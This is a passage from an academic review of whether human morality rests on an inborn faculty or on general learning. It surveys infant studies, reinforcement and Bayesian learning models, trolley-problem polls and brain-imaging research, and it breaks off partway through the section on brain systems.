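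Children have no experience of axe murder or embezzlement, and Dwyer could ask how they come to know that these are wrong. Prinz answers that adults explicitly tell children not to harm others, and that this rule covers new cases. This is an important difference from grammar, because parents state moral prohibitions all the time but hardly ever state rules of syntax.

The distinction between means and side effects is a better example for the nativists, since few parents teach it, but children can learn much that nobody teaches them. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-olds two minutes of nonsense syllables without pauses. Afterwards the infants could distinguish syllables that had regularly gone together from those that had only happened to be adjacent. This falls far short of learning syntax, let alone morality, but it means counting explicit lessons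 is a poor way to estimate what a child could have learned. Even what adults never condemn could be evidence for a child trying to work out a rule.

A direct test would require raising a child without moral guidance. The closest case is Victor, a boy of about twelve who came out of a French forest in 1799, apparently after growing up alone. His tutor, Jean Itard, once waited until Victor had done his lessons well, then scattered his books and dragged him towards the dark closet used to punish him. Victor, who usually submitted to punishment, fought back and bit him. Itard took this as proof of a sense of justice. Prinz points out that Itard had long been punishing Victor for theft, so the boy had received some moral training. Victor had also come to expect praise for good work, and even a rat can react violently when punishment replaces an expected reward.

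A universal moral grammar should also limit how much moralities can differ, but Prinz finds few signs of such a limit. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Western players offer about 45% on average, while the Machiguenga of Peru offered 26% on average and most often 15%. Even for incest within the immediate family, only 44% of cultures in one large sample had an explicit taboo. Prinz thinks humans may have an inborn tendency to avoid sex with close relatives, much as they avoid rotten food. In his view, this tendency becomes a moral rule only when a community punishes offenders and teaches them to feel ashamed.

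Nativists can reply that humans are born with a set of categories, such as harm or fairness, and that cultures differ in what they put in each category. This makes their view easier to reconcile with the anthropology, but it leaves more for children to learn.

### Applying an inborn rule

The regress that Railton takes from Hume is a problem for any inborn moral rule. A girl born with a rule against harming people on purpose would still have to recognise that a sarcastic remark can hurt, that a nurse giving an injection is not attacking anyone, and that her brother meant to knock over her toy tower. Any inborn rules for applying the first one would need interpreting too, so at some point she would have to rely on the same understanding of people and events that she uses for everything else.

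Mikhail can accept most of this. In his theory, the mind analyses a situation into causes, intentions, means and side effects before it applies moral principles. Universal grammar also depends on hearing and memory, and nobody counts that against it. So the regress rules out only a moral faculty that works alone, though it implies that general abilities do much of the difficult work. It also raises some difficulty for the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. If general learning can teach a child to recognise endless forms of harm, nativists need to explain why it could not also teach her that harming people is wrong.

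### Helpers and hinderers

Infants have had much less time to learn than three-year-olds, so many researchers hoped that studying infants would settle the matter. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed six- and ten-month-olds a wooden shape with eyes, which tried and failed to climb a hill. Sometimes a second shape pushed it up, and sometimes a third pushed it back down. An experimenter who did not know which was which then placed the helper and the hinderer within reach. All 12 of the younger infants and 14 of the 16 older ones reached for the helper. In 2010 Hamlin and colleagues found that three-month-olds, who are too young to reach, looked longer at the helper than at the hinderer. In *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers* (2013), Hamlin described such results as evidence for an "innate moral core".

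In 2012, Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber in the original display bounced when it reached the top. Infants might have preferred the helper because it appeared just before the bouncing. Hamlin responded with a new version in which the climber's eyes either looked fixedly up the hill or did not. Infants preferred the helper only when the climber's gaze showed where it wanted to go, which the bouncing cannot explain.

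Other laboratories had mixed results. Heyes (2019), a critic of nativism, reports in *Is morality a gadget?* that only 37% of experiments by other researchers had found the preference. Woo, Tan and Hamlin (2022), who defend the research in *Human Morality Is Based on an Early-Emerging Moral Core*, cite a combined analysis of published and unpublished studies in which about two-thirds of infants and toddlers preferred the character who behaved better. The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of experiments and the second is a share of children. If 13 of 20 infants in an experiment choose the helper, that is about two-thirds, but it could easily occur by chance, so the experiment would not count as having found the preference.

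In a much larger study in 2025, Kelsey Lucca and colleagues, including Hamlin, tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents. They could include 567 of them in their analysis, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Of the infants who saw one character help the climber and another hinder it, 49.34% chose the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

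This is strong evidence against the effect as Hamlin and colleagues first reported it. If nearly all infants preferred helpers in the hill scene, a study of this size would have detected it. The preference may be absent at this age, may be much weaker than researchers thought, or may develop later. But the study tested only one scene and one kind of response. Infants who understand who helped might still reach for either shape, and the result has no direct bearing on experiments with other scenes. The result also isn't evidence that children learn morality by general processes, since an inborn tendency can appear late, as puberty does. A successful replication would not have settled the question in favor of nativism either, because six-month-olds have already had plenty of experience of being helped.

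### The case for a moral core

Woo and colleagues, who wrote before these results appeared, defend a "moral core". They define it as a set of basic abilities to understand and evaluate morally relevant actions, which do not depend wholly on learning and which later experience extends. Besides the hill experiments, they cite similar preferences in quite different scenes. Infants of five and nine months reached for a puppet that had helped another open a box over one that had slammed the lid, but showed no preference when the puppets did the same things to a mechanical claw. Ten-month-olds avoided a shape that had rammed another.

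Infants put most weight on intentions. Eight-month-olds preferred a puppet that tried and failed to help over one that tried and failed to hinder, although five-month-olds did not. In another experiment, ten-month-olds watched one puppet give a character the toy it wanted while another gave it a different toy. The infants preferred the first puppet only if both puppets had been present earlier, when the character showed which toy it liked. Critics have suggested that infants simply prefer characters that move in the same direction as others or imitate them. That does not easily explain why the same movements produced a preference only when the puppets had been present earlier.

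These findings may show that infants' moral judgments depend more on general cognition than a separate moral faculty would suggest. In another experiment described by Woo and colleagues, a character struggled to open a box with a toy inside, and the toy was then moved to a different box. Eight-month-olds preferred a puppet that opened the old box for the character, while fifteen-month-olds preferred one that opened the new box. Eight-month-olds tend to think that someone opening a box wants to open the box, while older infants realise that the person wants what is inside. Their idea of who was helpful changed as their understanding of goals improved, as the continuum thesis predicts.

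It is also doubtful whether the preferences are moral. Infants of nine and fourteen months preferred a puppet that *hindered* a character whose taste in food differed from their own. This fails Railton's criterion of impartiality, though adults often fail it too. Prinz instead holds that someone has a moral attitude to an act only if they are disposed to feel guilt or shame for doing it and to blame others who do it. Reaching for a puppet does not show that an infant has either disposition.

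In a 2018 study by Enda Tan and colleagues, children who had preferred the kinder characters as infants were less likely to show callous and unemotional traits at age four, according to their caregivers. This suggests the infant tests measure something that lasts, although temperament and family life could each influence a child's behaviour at both ages.

### Toddlers who help

In experiments published in 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested whether 18-month-olds would help an adult who was struggling with a task. In one task, he dropped a clothes peg while hanging up washing and couldn't reach it. In another, he bumped into a closed cabinet with his arms full. Of the 24 children, 22 helped at least once, without reward or thanks. They were much less likely to pick up a peg that the adult had thrown down on purpose. Two years later, Warneken and Tomasello found that 20-month-olds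 who had received a toy for helping later helped less than those who had received only praise or nothing. If the children had been helping for rewards, the toys should have made them help more.

Heyes objects that researchers take such behaviour as a sign of genetic inheritance without asking where children could have learned it. By 18 months, a child has spent much of her life among adults who hand her things and are pleased when she hands them back. In a 2017 experiment, Audun Dahl and colleagues encouraged and praised some infants during simple helping tasks. Among infants under 15 months, those who were encouraged helped twice as often as the others, and they continued to help more for several turns after the encouragement stopped. Encouragement made no difference to older infants. Experience evidently plays a part in early helping, perhaps by strengthening an inborn interest in other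 people and their activities.

### Learning morality from others

The debate so far has contrasted genes with a child's own experience. Heyes adds culture, meaning information that people inherit from others through social interaction. Her example is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Children in West Africa learn from adults how to scrape, grate, wash and boil it, and would probably die of poisoning before they discovered the method alone.

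In her view, people also pass down cognitive gadgets, which are ways of thinking, such as language and imitation, that children build from general learning processes. Better versions of a gadget can spread through a population because people copy them, without genetic change.

In her 2019 paper, Heyes asked whether morality is a gadget and admitted that she had failed to find out, although she has since proposed such a gadget for thinking about norms. One obstacle is that researchers rarely separate learning *about* other people from learning *from* them. A girl who finds out that her brother cries when she hits him has learned about him. If she comes to see hitting as shameful because her mother does, she has learned from her mother. Her mother may teach her this without intending to, because people reveal their moral attitudes through tone of voice, choice of words and visible disgust or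 anger.

Heyes thinks even the tendency to feel what others feel may be learned. Newborns cry when they hear crying, which looks like inborn empathy, but they cry more at recordings of their own cries than at those of other newborns, and less at those of a six-month-old. She suggests they learn to associate crying with distress by hearing themselves cry when they are upset. In adults, 16 trials were enough to reverse the usual response to a smile, so that people tended to grimace instead. This shows that experience can change the response, but it could change an inborn response too. Neither result explains empathic concern, the wish to relieve another's distress.

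If morality were a cognitive gadget, meaning a specialized mechanism built through cultural learning, the continuum thesis would be right about how moral thinking develops but might be wrong about the mechanisms adults end up with.

### How much could be inborn?

The continuum thesis is compatible with infants having innate emotions and tendencies. Prinz himself accepts that humans inherit emotions such as fear and disgust, distress at the suffering of others, pleasure in company and a tendency to return favours, but he argues that none of these is moral in itself. He compares morality to the piano-playing that the psychologist B. F. Skinner taught pigeons with rewards. The pigeons had no gift for music and learned to play through a general process that could have taught them many other skills. Starlings, by contrast, learn their songs, including those of many other birds, with a system that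 evolved for learning song.

The thesis is therefore compatible with inborn biases that also operate outside morality, such as a strong interest in faces or an aversion to screams. It would even be compatible with an early preference for helpers, if that preference turned out to be part of how infants choose whom to approach. It would be false if humans had an inborn principle distinguishing harm as a means from harm as a side effect, or a starling-like system that learned only moral rules.

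Inborn concern for other people is the hardest case for the continuum thesis. A child might use general abilities to learn what is right and wrong, but care about it because of a separate inherited disposition. The thesis would then be correct about moral judgement but not about moral motivation.

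## How could general learning produce moral judgement?

Anyone who denies that children are born with a moral faculty has to explain how children learn to make moral judgements without one. "General learning" is too vague to test, so psychologists and computer scientists have proposed specific procedures, most of which also apply to other problems, such as finding a way through a maze or working out what a new word means. If a procedure reproduces people's moral judgements, general learning *could* have produced them. To show that it did, researchers need further evidence, ideally from a prediction made before the data are collected.

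### Learning from reward and punishment

A small boy pushes another child, who bursts into tears, and his father shouts at him. According to the theory of reinforcement learning, the boy stores a value V for pushing and corrects it after each experience:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The reward r is what he gets this time, and is negative if the experience is unpleasant. The part in brackets is the *prediction error*, the gap between what he got and what he expected. The learning rate α is the fraction of that gap he corrects each time. If V starts at 0, each push brings r = −10 and α = 0.2, then V falls to −2 after the first push, −3.6 after the second and −4.88 after the third. The steps get smaller because he increasingly expects the scolding.

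A *model-free* learner chooses by comparing stored values like this one, without considering what will happen next, while a *model-based* learner uses a model of the world to predict where each option leads. Model-free choice takes little effort but adapts slowly. For example, Railton always flips the light switch at the top of his cellar stairs, even when he is going down to replace the dead bulb.

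In 2013 Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett each used this distinction to explain why most people would divert the runaway trolley but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. A model-based learner compares one death with five in both cases. A model-free learner has a strongly negative value for pushing people, learned from the many times pushing turned out badly, and no such value for pulling levers. Few people have pushed anyone off a bridge, but people can also acquire stored values by watching others or hearing about their experiences.

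Researchers often model the conflict as a weighted average of the two values. Suppose each life counts as one unit, so the model-based value of pushing is +4, and the stored value is the boy's −4.88. With equal weights, pushing scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−4.88) = −0.44, and he refuses. Pulling a lever has a stored value of 0, so it scores +2. If the model-based system gets 60% of the weight, pushing scores about +0.45 and he does it. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how two people with the same experiences and the same concern for life could disagree because they weight the two systems differently.

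Greene had earlier explained the footbridge case as a quick emotional reaction overriding slower reasoning. The newer account does not divide emotion from reason. Both systems process information, and both need values, because knowing that five is more than one does not motivate someone who is indifferent to deaths.

Cushman extended the account to the distinctions between killing and letting die, and between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. Stored values attach mainly to actions, so killing sets off an aversion that letting someone die does not. Choosing a subgoal can also count as an action and have a stored value. The subgoal "harm a person" has usually led to tears and punishment, whereas "divert a train" has not, so harm used as a means feels worse than harm as a side effect. If this is right, people can make these judgements without the inborn principle that Mikhail proposed.

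Psychologists already knew about all these patterns, so the model fits them after the fact. Cushman also made a new prediction: pushing someone with one's hands should seem worse than pushing him equally hard with one's buttocks, because only the first is a typical way to hurt people. He left that experiment to others, but cited independent evidence for stored aversions. In a 2012 study, he and his colleagues asked people to perform pretend harms, such as hitting a plastic pipe inside a trouser leg with a hammer or firing a fake gun at the experimenter. The participants' blood vessels constricted more when they performed these acts than when they watched someone else do so, although they knew nobody would get hurt. In another study, people who said they would be upset to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife were more likely to condemn sacrificing one person for several, even when they answered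 the two sets of questions two years apart. Being upset at the sight of a footballer breaking his leg predicted this condemnation weakly or not at all.

Railton doubts that model-free learning explains why the footbridge judgement lasts so long. Stored values do change, though slowly. He would eventually stop flipping the light switch if the cellar light stayed broken for weeks, but philosophers who have thought about trolleys for years still feel that pushing is worse. A defender could answer that thinking about an exception differs from experiencing it, and that shoving people still has bad results in the philosophers' daily lives.

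More fundamentally, the formula does not specify where r comes from. If the boy minds only his father's shouting, he learns to stay out of trouble. To learn something closer to morality, he must mind the other child's tears, which means he must already find another person's distress unpleasant. Reinforcement explains how that aversion spreads to particular actions, but not whether it is inborn.

### Shocks for someone else

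*Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge et al., 2020) studied people learning to prevent real pain. On each trial, a participant chose between two pictures. Each picture led to its usual coloured "zone" about 70% of the time and otherwise to the other zone. There the participant made a second choice, which produced either an electric shock or no shock. The shocks were for the participant in some blocks and for a stranger in others, and the researchers delivered a tenth of the shocks at the end.

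The rare transitions distinguish the two kinds of learning. Suppose a participant picks the left-hand picture, lands in the zone it seldom leads to, and causes a shock. A model-free learner then avoids that picture, while a model-based learner picks it again because it will probably lead somewhere else.

The 36 people in the final analysis used both model-based and model-free learning. The estimated weight on model-based learning was 0.55 when the shocks were for themselves and 0.45 when they were for the stranger. The difference arose mainly because participants were quicker to abandon a choice that had hurt the stranger than one that had hurt themselves, whether or not the transition was rare.

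Before running the study, Lockwood and colleagues gave reasons to expect either result. Morality might need the complex representations that model-based learning provides, or avoiding harm to others might be so important socially that it quickly becomes a habit. Both guesses were reasonable, so the opposite result would not have counted against reinforcement learning as a theory. The difference was also modest, and the sample was small.

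Even so, the same basic model best described learning for oneself and for the stranger, and only the balance between the two systems changed. We would expect such a difference of degree if morality and cognition form a continuum. Lockwood and colleagues compare harmful actions to snakes and spiders, which people learn to fear unusually easily. Learning about harm to others would then be a special case of a general process. People might be born with this readiness to learn, or acquire it over years of being told off for hurting others.

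### Working out what a rule covers

People can think it wrong to marry a cousin without having suffered for it or seen anyone else suffer. Shaun Nichols thinks they usually learned such rules as children, by being told. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, accepts that reinforcement cannot explain all moral learning, but thinks it helps children learn the exceptions that adults seldom spell out. Children notice, for example, that people do not get punished for white lies, and that some of the white lies they are told hardly hurt them.

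A learner who hears a rule may still not know how much it covers. When a teacher tells a girl off for dropping litter, the rule might forbid only dropping litter, or it might also forbid leaving other people's litter on the ground. Dropping litter would break either version of the rule, so no example of it can show that the wider version is wrong.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, propose that people choose between rules by the *size principle*, which also plays a part in learning words. Among the hypotheses that fit the examples, the smallest is the most probable. Suppose the narrow rule covers four kinds of violation and the wide rule covers those four and four more. If examples come up at random, each has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the wide one. Five examples that fit both rules then favour the narrow one by 2⁵ = 32 to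 1, assuming the girl thought both equally likely at the start. If the wide rule were correct, it would be odd that nobody got into trouble for leaving litter where it was.

This reasoning is not specific to morality. In May's example, a friend has dice with between six and ten sides and picks one. If she rolls a number below six twelve times in a row, she is probably rolling the six-sided die.

A blog post, *Learning social rules* (2016), describes some of the experiments. Participants read examples in which somebody broke a rule by doing something that caused a certain outcome. They extended the rule to similar cases with different actions and outcomes, but not to people who had failed to prevent such an outcome. The size principle predicts this, but so does the nativist idea that people are born expecting rules to concern actions. The participants were also adults who had been learning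 rules all their lives, so they may have learned this expectation before the experiments.

The size principle alone does not easily explain another finding. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, point out that participants needed only one example of someone causing an outcome on purpose to conclude that the rule did not cover allowing it. With the numbers above, one example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have formed an *overhypothesis*, a general expectation about what rules are like, because most rules they have met concern actions. If nine out of ten known rules were narrow, a learner would start with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a narrow rule, and one example would raise them to 18 to 1.

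Ayars and Nichols then exposed participants to other kinds of rules, including rules about consequences and rules that people can break without meaning to, and this changed what they expected of the next rule. This is better evidence for learning than the earlier results, because a fixed inborn bias would not have changed. It does not rule out an inborn starting point that experience can adjust.

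Nichols also applies the size principle to the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. The outcomes people bring about on purpose are a subset of those they knowingly bring about, so a child who hears only about deliberate harm has reason to infer a rule against only deliberate harm, even if nobody mentions the distinction. He uses agreement and disagreement, rather than the size principle, to explain why people think stealing is wrong everywhere but marrying a cousin is wrong only in some places. Learners treat agreement as evidence that a rule applies everywhere and disagreement as evidence that it depends on the place, much as an Australian child who sees films in which July is a summer month works out that seasons depend on where one lives.

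Many everyday wrongs do not fit the narrow pattern because they are failures to act. May's examples are unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. Nichols could reply that children hear enough about such failures to infer wider rules, but this needs checking against what adults tell them. Nativists could also argue that the law of negligence, self-defence and duress is far more complex than anything in the experiments.

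The size principle also ranks hypotheses but doesn't supply them. To prefer a rule against causing harm over a rule against allowing it, the girl must already be able to tell causing from allowing. She probably can, since she needs the same distinction to understand why a glass broke. But countless other narrow rules fit her evidence, such as one against dropping litter on weekdays, and an inborn tendency might be what stops her from considering them.

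Good statistical reasoning can also produce a narrow-minded morality. If every example of theft involves a neighbour, the evidence favours a rule against stealing from neighbours over a rule against stealing from anyone. Learners could arrive at the narrower rule without any hostility to outsiders, but that does not settle whether they should trust it. May's main criticism of Nichols's theory is that the evidence is mostly what parents and society treat as a violation, which makes it hard to explain how anyone first came to reject an accepted rule.

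### Whose interests count?

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) tries to explain how children pick up the morality around them and how a society's morality changes. It focuses on how people balance the interests of different individuals. For example, some societies regard hiring one's brother as corrupt, while others think it monstrous to hire a stranger over him. Adults rarely explain the principle behind such choices, so children have to infer it from what adults do.

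The model describes a person's values with a utility function that includes other people's utilities. In a simple form:

Uᵢ(s) = Rᵢ(s) + Σⱼ αᵢⱼUⱼ(s), summing over everyone except i

Here Rᵢ(s) is the welfare that person i experiences in situation s, and αᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to person j. (This α is not the learning rate above.) Suppose Ann can give up 2 units of welfare so that Ben gains 6. If she gives him a weight of 0.5 and he cares only about himself, her utility changes by −2 + 0.5 × 6 = +1, so she helps. If she gives him a weight of only 0.2, her utility would change by −0.8, so she doesn't help. The function is *recursive* because Ben's utility may in turn include Ann's. If he gives her a weight of 0.2 and her weight on him is still 0.5, her gain from helping rises from 1 to about 1.11, because she also values his pleasure at her being better off.

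A child could not learn a separate weight for every pair of people, so in the model the weights come from a smaller set of general principles, such as favouring relatives, favouring one's own group or caring about everybody. The child observes particular choices and uses Bayesian inference, raising the probability of whichever explanation made those choices more likely. Suppose a boy is unsure whether his mother cares only about relatives or about everyone, and he sees her give up her seat to a stranger. If someone who cares about everyone would do that 80% of the time and someone who cares only about relatives 10% of the time, her choice favours the explanation that she cares about everyone by 8 to 1. A second, independent choice of the same kind makes it 64 to 1. The inference is *hierarchical* because it works on two levels, from single acts to the weights behind them and from those weights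 to general principles. The boy can then predict how she will treat people he has never met.

The boy can know his mother's values without sharing them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add two motives for changing one's values. In *external alignment*, learners move towards the values of people they care about. This passes morality from parents to children, but it tends to average out differences over generations, and it cannot explain where new moral ideas come from. In *internal alignment*, learners reduce conflicts between their general principles and their feelings about particular people. If a woman who distrusts foreigners becomes fond of a foreign colleague, she can remove the conflict by giving more weight to foreigners in general, including those she has never met.

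This could explain why some moral changes happen faster than one generation replaces another. May explains changing American attitudes to homosexuality in a similar way. Polls found the shift across age groups, ethnic groups and religious denominations, so it cannot have come mainly from younger people with more liberal parents. He thinks it came more from people learning that relatives, friends and colleagues they already loved or respected were gay, and having to reconcile this with their disapproval.

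Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues knew about changes like this one when they designed their model, and they explored it through simulation. The model shows how rapid change could happen, but it has not predicted any particular case. Consistency alone also does not determine the direction of change, because the woman could resolve the conflict by cooling towards her colleague or by deciding that he is an exception. The model assumes that she adjusts the principle to fit the person, which is part of what needs explaining.

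It also assumes that people start with some concern for others. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues treat the inclination to give other people's welfare some weight as part of a universal human core, and people then learn how much weight to give and to whom.

A more recent paper, *A computational theory of learning moral weights*, uses reinforcement instead. Its simulated agents change the weight they give to someone's welfare according to whether considering that person led to better or worse results than expected. In its market environments, for example, agents do better by cooperating with strangers. This explains where the weights come from, but it fits uneasily with moral concern as most people understand it, because a shopkeeper who values strangers only for the money they bring in does not yet care about them for their own sake.

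### Imagining what sort of person would do it

In the procedures described so far, learners mostly evaluate actions, rules and outcomes. Railton thinks people also judge what an action reveals about the person who performs it, using models of other minds that they build from infancy. *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton 2020) describes how infants learn to predict adults, the most important part of their environment. Infants also decide whom to imitate based on how they have seen adults treat third parties.

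Railton compares this with the way rats learn a maze. A resting rat's brain replays routes through the maze, including short cuts the rat has never taken. At an important junction, its brain activity traces each path ahead before the rat chooses. He suggests that people explore social situations in the same way, by imagining doing something, how it would look to others and how they would explain it afterwards.

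To examine this idea, Railton polled students in his introductory ethics classes about trolley cases, some familiar and some new. In *Loop*, the side track curves back to the main one, so the trolley stops only because it hits a large man standing there. In *Beckon*, the student can stop the trolley by gesturing to a large man, who will step trustingly onto the track and die. In *Wave*, the student waves five workers off the track, but a sixth person also sees the signal and steps in front of the trolley. In *Bus*, the student can push a large man onto a suicide bomber to save five passengers. Railton also asked whether students would trust a roommate or friend more or less after learning that they had done one of these acts.

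| Case | Should do it | Should not | Would trust the person more | Would trust the person less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 85% | 13% | 26% | 18% |
| Loop | 90% | 7% | no figure | no figure |
| Wave | 87% | 13% | 20% | 13% |
| Footbridge | 41% | 59% | 0% | 78% |
| Beckon | 42% | 58% | 0% | 79% |
| Bus | 70% | 28% | 41% | 20% |

Beckon is a problem for the simplest model-free account. Gesturing to someone does not usually hurt anybody, and the movement is almost the same as in Wave, yet students judged Beckon much as they judged Footbridge. In Bus, by contrast, most of them approved of shoving a man to a violent death. A defender of stored values could say that the action in Beckon is "luring someone into danger", which people do learn to avoid, but an account that allows such abstract descriptions can fit almost any result.

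Loop is a problem for explanations based on means and side effects, because 90% of students approved even though the man's body stops the trolley. But more controlled experiments have found that people judge a harm more severely when it involves using someone as a means, even when nobody pushes anyone. The students may have approved of Loop partly because it resembled Switch. Railton acknowledges that asking about several cases in one class may have encouraged them to give consistent answers.

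The trust figures best fit Railton's own explanation. Students may have sensed that only an unusually callous person could bring himself to push the man or beckon him to his death. Their distrust seems to reflect more than disapproval of the act, since about two-fifths thought one should push or beckon, but nobody said they would trust a friend more for having done it. Other researchers have found that people who favour pushing tend to score higher on measures of psychopathy. Railton also asked which potential victims felt closest when students pictured the scene. In Beckon 65% named the man who would die, as did 58% in Footbridge, compared with 28% in Switch and 16% in Wave. He thinks the victim feels close in Beckon because the plan depends on the man's trust.

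These were classroom polls, and Railton says that they do not replace experiments. Each question had about 30 to 55 answers. He changed the wording over the years, and students saw each other's results before answering the next question. The stories also differ in many ways at once. Bus involves terrorism as well as pushing, and the student is among those under threat. Railton says he is speculating about what students imagine, and he fitted his account to answers he already had.

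Railton also reasoned that if trolley judgements depend on what an act reveals about the person doing it, they should be easier to change when no individual has to act. He asked his students whether society should program self-driving cars to swerve to save five pedestrians. At first 82% said yes if this would kill one pedestrian, but only 38% if it would kill the car's passenger. After students had considered whose point of view they were taking, approval in the second case rose to 57%, and to 63% a week later. Railton contrasts this with the persistence of the original trolley judgements, but his students changed their minds about those too. By the end of one recent term, 56% said they should push the man off the footbridge, so those judgements may just change more slowly.

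### Learning from how decisions turn out

Someone who can both follow rules and weigh consequences has to decide which to rely on. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) tested whether people learn this from experience. Across four experiments, 2,328 participants faced 13 realistic dilemmas, such as whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders. One option followed a moral rule and the other seemed to have better consequences. After each choice, participants read the outcome. For some, cost-benefit reasoning always turned out well and following the rule always turned out badly. For the rest, it was the other way round.

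In the first experiment, participants in the group where cost-benefit reasoning succeeded chose it 52% of the time in the first dilemma and 68% in the last. In the other group, the figure fell from 56% to 44%. Maier and colleagues had registered these predictions in advance, and choices shifted in the same way in later experiments. Participants' ratings of how right an action was changed less than their choices, and the effect on ratings was not significant in every experiment. Learning from outcomes may therefore affect what people do more than what they think is right.

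Maier and colleagues wanted to know whether participants were learning about *strategies*, such as "follow the rule", or only about acting and not acting. They could separate the two because the rule sometimes required action and sometimes forbade it. Their model of strategy learning keeps a running estimate of how often each strategy succeeds. A learner who starts with no opinion and sees cost-benefit reasoning succeed three times and fail once might put its chance of success at (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or two-thirds.

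In the second experiment, models of strategy learning best fit 89% of participants for whom cost-benefit reasoning succeeded, but only 28% of those for whom following rules succeeded. Nobody had predicted this gap, but it appeared again in the next two experiments. Maier and colleagues suggest that cost-benefit reasoning is a single strategy, whereas the rule changed from one dilemma to the next, so people who learned about particular rules had little chance to use what they had learned. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the data and have not yet tested it by keeping the rule the same throughout.

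The prediction that people who learned about strategies would apply the lesson elsewhere held up better. The second experiment suggested that only these people did so, and Maier and colleagues then registered the prediction and tested it on new participants. In the fourth experiment, participants answered the follow-up questions about two hours later on average, in what looked like an unrelated study by other researchers. Among people whose choices gave strong evidence of strategy learning, those who had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed were more willing to accept harm for the greater good. They also gave more of a sum of money to charities supporting medical research that some people object to, such as deliberately infecting healthy volunteers to test vaccines. Participants trying to please the experimenters would have had little reason to apply the lesson in a different study. In the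 third experiment, however, the effect on donations was not significant across all participants.

In a follow-up study, *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues tested whether strategy learning is model-free or model-based. They gave 130 people a version of Lockwood's task in which the first choice was a moral dilemma. A runaway wagon carried pathogens. Participants could send it towards a reservoir, risking an outbreak expected to kill about two people, or down a closed track towards a colleague, breaking a rule and risking one death. A computer sent the wagon the wrong way 30% of the time.

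Over 125 trials, participants showed the signs that the researchers had specified beforehand for both kinds of learning, with an average weight of 45% on the model-based kind. The effects were small. After a normal transition, they repeated their choice 90% of the time if the outcome was good and 87% if it was bad. Because the dilemma never changed, participants may have learned only which track was safer, and nothing general about rules or consequences.

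At least 95% of participants in Maier's experiments showed some form of learning from outcomes, and Maier and colleagues suggest that everyone might be a "consequentialist learner", even people who insist on following rules whatever happens. That goes further than the evidence, because one strategy failed every time, and a person who thinks lying is wrong in itself might take repeated failures as a sign that she had misjudged the situations. The researchers also classed outcomes as good or bad by the participants' own evaluations, so participants were learning how to bring about results they already thought good. The experiments do not show how they came to think so.

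## Do moral and other thinking share the same brain systems?

A learning model can match people's moral judgements without working the way their brains do. Researchers have therefore looked for more direct evidence in brain scans and in people whose moral thinking developed unusually or changed after an injury. If morality had its own faculty, scans might show a region that is active only when people think about moral problems, and damage to that region might destroy moral judgement while leaving other thinking intact.

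### The search for a moral region

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. Researchers usually compare a moral task with a similar task that has no moral content. In 2001 and 2002, Jorge Moll and colleagues asked people in a scanner to judge moral statements, such as "The elderly are useless", and neutral ones, such as "The elderly sleep more at night". Several regions responded more to the moral statements. Other teams used trolley problems and stories about accidents and found much the same regions, all of which also have non-moral functions.

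| Region | Where it is | What else it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) | Lower inner part of the frontal lobe | Combining feelings and other considerations into a choice |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Upper outer part of the frontal lobe | Slow deliberation and overriding habits |
| Temporoparietal junction (TPJ) | Above and behind the ear | Working out beliefs and intentions; redirecting attention |
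| Amygdala | Deep in the temporal lobe | Learning what is valuable or threatening |
| Precuneus | Inner surface, towards the back | Remembering events from one's own life |

*The default mode network and social understanding of others*, a 2014 review, describes how this scatter led researchers such as Liane Young and James Dungan to stop looking for a brain region dedicated to morality, which nobody had found. They asked instead what general processes contribute to moral judgement.

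*Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 50 articles, 22 in which participants faced moral dilemmas and 28 in which they judged more straightforward cases. Both kinds of task activated the inner prefrontal cortex, the precuneus and the TPJ on both sides of the brain. Other studies had found similar patterns when people think about mental states. Dilemmas seemed to involve the TPJ more and straightforward cases the vmPFC more, but Fu and colleagues used a lenient statistical threshold for that comparison.

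Much of the shared core belongs to the *default network*, a set of regions whose activity tends to fall when people concentrate on something outside themselves. The network is active when people remember their past, imagine their future or consider what someone else is thinking. For example, a girl who finds her brother standing over a broken cup may recall what he did last time, imagine how he could have avoided the accident and work out what he meant to do.

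*Parcellation-Based Connectivity Model of the Judgement Core*, a meta-analysis of 46 fMRI studies, found that moral and social judgement both involved the default network, while judgements about risk involved a different one. Moral thinking therefore seems to share brain systems with thinking about people more than with judgement in general. A system for thinking about people would be specialised but not specifically moral, like the norm-learning mechanism that Margolis and Laurence discuss.

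### Same place, same process?

Two tasks can activate the same spot in the brain without involving the same process. The smallest unit in a typical fMRI scan is a cube two or three millimetres across, which contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. Some of these neurons could respond to moral problems and others to ordinary social ones, and an average across the cube would hide the difference.

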